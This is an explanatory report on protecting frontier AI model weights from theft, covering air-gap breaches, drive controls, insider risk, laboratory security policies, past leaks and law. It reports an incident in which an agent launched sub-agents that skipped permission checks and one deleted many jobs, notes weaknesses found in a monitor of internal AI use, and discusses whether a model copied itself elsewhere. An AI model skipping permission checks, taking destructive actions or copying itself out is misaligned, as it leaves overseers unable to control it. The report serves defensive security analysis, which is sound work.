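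Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a related prototype from the three national laboratories that share Venado. Each laboratory trained the model on its own data, which it could not easily share. After each phase of training, software collected the weights from all three, averaged them and sent the result back for the next phase. The laboratories needed a joint memorandum to permit the exchange of weights. The exchange ran over a network, but if a phase lasts a day or more, couriers could carry the weights instead. The prototype works, which is encouraging for the SL5 design, but it doesn't show that the method can keep up with ordinary training at the frontier, which a commercial laboratory would care about.

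Each journey also adds to the risk of losing a drive. With four sites, one of which does the averaging, three drives come in and three go out each day, which makes 600 journeys in a 100-day run. If one journey in 10,000 ended with a lost drive, the chance of losing at least one would be about 6 per cent. Encryption should stop anyone who finds a lost drive from reading its contents. But staff would be tempted to reuse the drives, and past attackers have looked for drives that move between isolated networks.

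### How attackers have crossed real air gaps

Two cases made the danger widely known. The first was in 2008, when a malicious program called Agent.BTZ spread from an infected flash drive into the American military's classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the case in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. He wrote that the program made it possible to transfer data to servers under foreign control, but did not say what, if anything, was lost. The Pentagon banned flash drives for more than a year.

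Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, physically damaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no connection to the internet. It also spread to computers in many other countries, so whoever released it evidently could not control where the copies went.

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed 17 malicious frameworks, or sets of programs that work together, that attackers had built for isolated networks over a 15-year period. All 17 relied on USB drives and attacked Windows, as SecurityWeek reported, and four appeared in 2020 alone. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* adds that every framework used the drives both to get in and to take data out. Over 75 per cent used malicious files of two particular types on the drives to break in or to spread inside the network. The 75 per cent figure is sometimes misreported as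 the share that relied on USB drives at all.

ESET counted only software that set up a hidden offline channel between an isolated network and an attacker outside. The count would leave out a chip altered in the factory or an employee who copies files to his own drive. The review therefore shows that attackers chose USB drives when they had to keep an offline channel open, but not that every breach of an air gap involves one.

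ESET also found no actual or suspected use of covert channels such as radio, light or sound, though such an attack might well go unnoticed. Still, a laboratory that has to choose between better control of its drives and thicker shielding should probably start with the drives.

More recently, a group called GoldenJackal also used USB drives to steal sensitive information from isolated European government systems at least three times. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* covers ESET's 2024 report on the group. Nobody has established who the group works for.

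None of these cases involved a model's weights, and stealing weights would differ in two ways. First, most large AI clusters run Linux, for which ESET found no such tools, though the office computers where staff prepare drives may well run Windows, and an attacker with a state's budget can write new software. Second, weights are much larger than documents, passwords and keys. ProjectSauron, an espionage program that went undetected for five years, could hide several hundred megabytes on a drive, according to Schneier (2016), in *Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware*. Documents, passwords and keys would go out on the first trip, but at 500 megabytes a trip, the 4-bit model would need 1,050 trips and the version compressed to 150 gigabytes would need 300.

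### What each control leaves open

Many organisations remove or block the ports on their isolated machines, which prevents careless use and makes a hurried theft more difficult. But at least one import station needs a working port, so an attacker will concentrate on that machine. Servers also contain drives, which technicians remove when they fail. In a hall with 10,000 drives and a failure rate of 1 per cent a year, they remove about 100 a year as part of their normal work. Unless the organisation encrypts its storage and destroys dead drives on site, drives that may hold weights will regularly leave without arousing suspicion.

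A stricter measure is to register drives, so that computers accept only devices on a list and reject, for example, a USB stick found in a car park. The ProjectSauron malware bypassed this control by making infected machines treat its drives as approved devices, even where security software blocked unknown ones. Registration also can't prevent an authorised person from copying a file they shouldn't onto an approved drive.

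Under a one-way import rule, a drive that enters the isolated area never leaves it, and staff destroy it inside. All the frameworks in ESET's review depended on drives coming back out with the stolen data, so this rule is probably the most valuable of the cheap measures against theft. An inward data diode has the same effect without drives. Write-once optical discs are another possibility, because malicious code on the receiving machine can't add anything to a finished disc. The 2.1-terabyte model would take 21 discs of 100 gigabytes, which is tedious but feasible a few times a year.

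One-way import does not keep malicious content out, and Stuxnet showed that malware can sabotage an isolated system without anything leaving it. A laboratory also cannot apply one-way import everywhere, because the SL5 design needs drives to move from one enclave to another, and a developer that supplies models to customers has to export them from somewhere.

Patching helps against known attacks, but isolated machines tend to get patches late. Within ten years, researchers found more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles one of the two file types in ESET's review, and Microsoft fixed them. The fixes protect an isolated machine only after someone carries them in, on the kind of medium that the attacks use. Alexis Dorais-Joncas of ESET said air gapping is no "silver bullet" because it doesn't stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems and poor habits.

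Searches at the exit are the last chance to find a drive that shouldn't be leaving. Guards can easily find a box of hard disks, but they will often miss a memory card that weighs less than a gram. If 200 employees each leave the area twice a day, guards carry out about 100,000 searches in a working year, and few workplaces will tolerate searches thorough enough to find a card every time. If guards find nine cards in ten, a thief who tries once still has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the whole model. The prospect of arrest will deter many people, though perhaps not someone whose family a foreign intelligence service has threatened.

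Guards also search for objects and can't inspect the data on them. If an approved, sealed drive leaves with the right paperwork, nobody at the door can tell whether it holds one model or two. The export computer has to establish that, and the two people who approve the export need a way to check what the computer wrote, such as a second machine that reads the finished drive and compares its contents with the request.

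### Following a copy after the drive has left

Once a drive is outside, its owner can track the drive and the key, but not the data. A custody log records who had the drive and when, but not whether someone connected it to a computer, because reading a drive need not leave a trace on it. The seal is meant to reveal such access. A good seal makes secret access difficult, but the attacker at the top of RAND's scale may be able to open and replace it, and needs the drive for only 18 minutes.

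Encryption makes this uncertainty tolerable while the drive is in transit. The owner doesn't need to know how many clones of an encrypted drive exist as long as only the intended chip has received the key. Keys are much easier to track than copies because a key server can record every release. Once the receiving site decrypts the weights, it can make further copies under its own keys, unless the weights stay inside protected hardware that can't export them. The key server has no record of these copies, so the developer will learn of them only if the site reports them or a watermarked copy turns up.

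Proving that no copy exists is harder still. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a commentary on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, calls on OpenAI to show that its model did not leave a copy of itself on someone else's computer, though the writer considers such a copy fairly unlikely. A laboratory can answer such a demand only with records it was already keeping. If its counters show that a total of 20 gigabytes left the protected area, and the smallest usable version of the model takes up 150 gigabytes, no complete copy went out by cable.

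The same calculation applies to drives. A site that destroys every drive on the premises, except a few exports that a second machine has read and checked, can establish an upper limit on how much data left by approved routes. A single unregistered memory card would make that limit meaningless, so the proof is only as reliable as the site's searches and port controls.

A developer that delivers its model to someone else's building doesn't have those records. Vox's reporter saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes at Los Alamos, where the laboratory keeps its most sensitive nuclear data off any accessible network. A computing centre has ordinary reasons to back up its data, and a backup of Venado's storage could include o3 unless someone excluded it. OpenAI could find out by asking the laboratory, or by inspecting the tapes if its contract and the inspectors' clearances allow it.

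## What laboratories do against copying, and whether insiders can be stopped

Air gaps, egress limits and protected chips all leave some people with access, because somebody has to approve the code that runs next to the weights, replace failed drives and edit the list of trusted machines. A laboratory has to decide how many such people it needs and what would stop one of them from taking a copy.

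Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat. The figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently. If one person can reach the weights alone, theft requires only one person who would steal them, but if access takes two people, it requires two.

| People with access | Chance of at least one willing person | Chance of at least two |
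|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 71% |

A two-person rule helps a great deal in a small group and much less in a large one. The last column overstates the rule's protection in practice, because an honest but busy colleague may approve a request that looks routine, and an intelligence service can deliberately recruit two people.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic seems to have published the most detail about its precautions. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures that came with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections added more than 100 security controls.

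An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The second approval also helps against outsiders, because a thief who has taken over one employee's account still needs it.

Anthropic employees' devices run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need cryptographic signatures and in some cases extra reviews, although Claude helps review routine changes. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of the company's staff worked in security or related roles, just within the 5 to 10 per cent expected under its standard. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep model weights on air-gapped networks, and called its limits on outbound data a step in that direction.

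In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls. People can log in to systems with weights only from devices that the company manages and has approved, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Stolen credentials should fail when someone uses them from an unapproved network. Another control blocks writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, which should reduce the number of forgotten copies.

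Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on 31 August, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. By then the company had reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. The effort began in early April, when Anthropic judged its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and most of the work was under way before the July incidents. The company hasn't published how many accounts still have standing access.

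### What Anthropic promises now

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to meet a set standard for each level of capability before it went ahead. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. For the industry, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. It doesn't commit to reaching SL4 unilaterally.

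For models that automate research, the recommendations also call for controls on insiders that restrain everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to keep complete logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Its plans also include "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, and it had begun two such projects by April 2026.

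The company explains the split as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. But it promises to delay its own work as needed if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic's explanation answers this objection better for pausing training than for securing model weights. A developer that stops training gives up its lead, but one that secures its weights well can keep working, though more slowly, and its security is useful even when a competitor's is poor.

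### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other developers give fewer details. In 2024, OpenAI described an internal service that grants temporary access to sensitive resources, including weights, only after approval. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI also kept much of its proprietary technology on offline computers and blocked outgoing connections by default. Staff could enter some rooms only with an approved fingerprint, and could discuss certain projects only with colleagues who had been told about them. Since the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI has also kept some weights in restricted storage.

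The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends SL2 for models that give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are recommendations for the field, and the framework doesn't show which level Google has reached.

Meta's framework of February 2025 would restrict access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. For critical-risk models, Meta also promises protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which gives it wide discretion. xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but it published little that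 would let a reader test the claim.

### What outsiders have checked

Almost everything in these accounts is self-reported. Anthropic holds several certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, for which outside auditors examine how a company manages its security. These show that it has procedures and follows them, but not that the procedures would stop a determined thief. Outside experts also audited the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, but Anthropic has described that audit only in general terms.

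METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed only the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the second report, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since repaired.

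The August report also lists ten controls on model weights, and Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying the six. The redaction is defensible because a list of exceptions would help a thief. The public can't judge the controls without that list, but an independent reviewer with the full text could. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can order such a review but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company's policy requires outside review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model past the threshold for automated research.

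An incident in the August report shows a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were missing. Copying a file deletes nothing, so an unmonitored theft could have gone unnoticed unless another control, such as a limit on outgoing data, had caught it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely stop agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all work on sensitive clusters.

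### Where the laboratories stand on RAND's scale

In May 2025, Thiergart put most leading laboratories between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some still much lower. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both are informal judgements, and no laboratory has published a test against RAND's list. If both are about right, the field as a whole moved up by less than one level in roughly a year.

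Anthropic's August report supports the upper limit. According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop nation-state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this admission is more credible than a claim of strong security would be.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard may not meet even RAND's SL3 on insiders. SL3 includes an insider with real access, while ASL-3 covers only "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who neither have access to systems that process weights nor can request it. The company therefore promises protection only against the employees least able to steal the weights. Its two-person rule should hinder the others too, but Anthropic doesn't claim that this is enough.

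### The dispute over cloud companies

The exclusion of some insiders led to a public argument in late 2025 about whether Anthropic was keeping its own policy. A critic outside the company reasoned like this:

1. The ASL-3 standard promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude's weights are in many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models of their own.
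3. With a senior executive's support, an espionage team at one of them could get to the machines and conceal the visit.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights while a machine was using them. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs sets out the protections that would make this much harder, and ordinary data centres lack most of them.

The critic concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach, and complained that the policy promised more than the company could deliver. He thought the theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. He didn't call the use of cloud providers reckless.

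Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the ASL-3 protections apply in every environment, including the cloud, and that he couldn't discuss particular partners. The company's 2025 report requires partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and penetration tests. Another employee said the scenario was out of scope because the policy had excluded sophisticated insiders since 14 May 2025. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

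The critic answered that nearly everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He said readers would expect the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but it might cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it included employees of the cloud companies. The second employee then narrowed his claim, saying he had understood the excluded group as people with authorised access to the weights. He didn't think thousands of people at the partners had that access. On that reading, the standard does cover cloud staff who can reach the machines but lack that authorisation. His impression was that Anthropic is well protected against them, though he didn't know all the details.

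That clarification withdrew the simplest defence and left the factual question of whether someone with only physical access could get the weights out. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that none of its operators, however senior, can log in to a customer's machine, and the security company NCC Group found no gaps in that design. NCC Group's review is a real outside check on what staff can do through the system, but it doesn't cover what they could do by opening the server, as in the 2025 attacks on protected processors.

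A cloud company that tried this would risk prosecution and the loss of its customers, so the danger seems small for now. But the policy promised protection against a type of attacker, however unlikely an attempt was, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic had that protection in its partners' buildings.

The 2026 rewrite didn't clear up the confusion. The February Risk Report again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, the same wording that had caused it. Anthropic also dropped the detailed lists of required controls from its policy because it found them "overly rigid". Critics would now find it harder to start a similar dispute, since the company has made fewer exact promises.

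### Leaks and thefts so far

| Case | What got out | Who was responsible | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Chip and software designs | Linwei Ding, an engineer | Google learned of his Chinese start-up and searched its logs |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Unknown | A public download link |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details of its technology from staff messages | An outside hacker | Press reports a year later |
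| Mistral, 2024 | Weights | An employee of a customer | Users recognised the model's answers |
| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Confidential documents | A departing engineer | xAI's review of its security logs |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview, but no weights | Contractors of outside vendors | A tip from outside |

Neither of the two leaks of weights required a break-in at a laboratory, because the developer had already given the file to people whose conduct it couldn't supervise. Meta had sent LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted it on an internet forum. Mistral had given an early model to a customer, and Mistral's chief executive said that an over-enthusiastic employee of the customer had leaked it. That copy was compressed and had a watermark, so Mistral could recognise it, but by then anyone could download it.

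Ding's case is the best documented theft by an insider. Thiergart cited it as a failure at a company that most people regard as a leader in security. She called the documents classified, but they were Google's trade secrets. According to the American indictment, Ding copied files to a personal account for about a year from May 2022 while he took on roles at Chinese technology companies. When Google noticed a further upload in December 2023 and questioned him, he said he only wanted a record of his work. Google discovered the earlier uploads after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. For part of that time, Google's entry records showed him in his American office while he was in China, because a colleague had scanned his badge.

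In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. He took no weights, so the case provides little evidence about whether an egress limit would stop someone from taking a model. But it shows that a company can have the evidence in its logs for a year and a half without anyone looking for it.

Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They could use Mythos Preview, then on limited release, for about two weeks according to rud.is, or several weeks according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning of the access. According to Attack Surface AI, which appears to describe the same incident, an unauthorised group reached the model on the day it launched. Roughly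 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's models for such companies over almost a year, and only the companies had vetted them.

Laboratories can also expose information through carelessness. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files at public web addresses, including a draft announcement of a new model.

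No insider or state is publicly known to have taken the full weights of a leading closed model from its developer's own systems. The controls may work, or nobody may have tried hard enough. Skilled thieves may also have gone undetected, since a state that has stolen a model gains nothing by announcing it.

### Vetting the people who remain

Background checks can reveal a criminal record, large debts or fake references. They are much worse at predicting whether someone with a clean record will take a bribe three years later, or give in when a foreign intelligence service threatens a relative.

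The SL5 Standard divides staff into five levels of sensitivity so that a laboratory can concentrate its strictest checks on the people who could do the most damage. At the top are the custodians, one of whom must take part in any operation on the weights. The grading also limits how many people need the most intrusive vetting, because researchers who send approved programs to the model and read the results don't have to handle the weights.

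Thiergart and colleagues reasonably doubt that a private company's vetting is enough against a state. An employer can call former managers and search public records, but it can't consult intelligence files or compel a foreign bank to explain a payment. Employment and privacy law also limits how closely it can watch people after hiring them.

Thiergart said in her talk that the American government's clearance process, the obvious alternative, is too slow for the industry. A very high proportion of the technical staff are not American citizens, and some of them may be irreplaceable. She also thought that dividing knowledge as strictly as secret government programmes usually do would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. She wants a new system that accepts foreigners who pass suitable checks. None exists yet, so a laboratory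 has to choose between weaker checks and a smaller pool of talent.

This makes limits on what one person can do alone more important than judging who is trustworthy. An insider who needs a colleague's approval, can run only signed code and can't bring in a drive has to defeat several controls, even if he has deceived the people who vetted him. These limits also protect honest employees, because a foreign intelligence service gains less by threatening someone who can't deliver the weights alone.

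### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. "Adequate" is vague, so the Commission backs a code of practice that companies may sign to show they comply.

Signatories have to name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists measures such as a register of every device and place where weights are stored, explicit authorisation for access, encryption, and background checks on people who might gain access to the weights, but a company may use others that achieve the same purpose. The code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice (METR, 2025). Anthropic,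 OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

The code exempts a model from its security duties if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. If open models stay only a few months behind closed ones, those duties may lapse soon after a model's release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. It sets no minimum level of security, but it prohibits materially false statements about whether a company follows its published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general could therefore take up a dispute like the one over the cloud companies. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on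 1 January 2027.

The rules on reporting a theft differ greatly. Under the European code, a developer must report the exfiltration of weights within five days of learning of it. In California, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a laboratory's best model without the laboratory having to report it to the state under that heading. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules under which unauthorised exfiltration of weights would itself be a critical safety incident.
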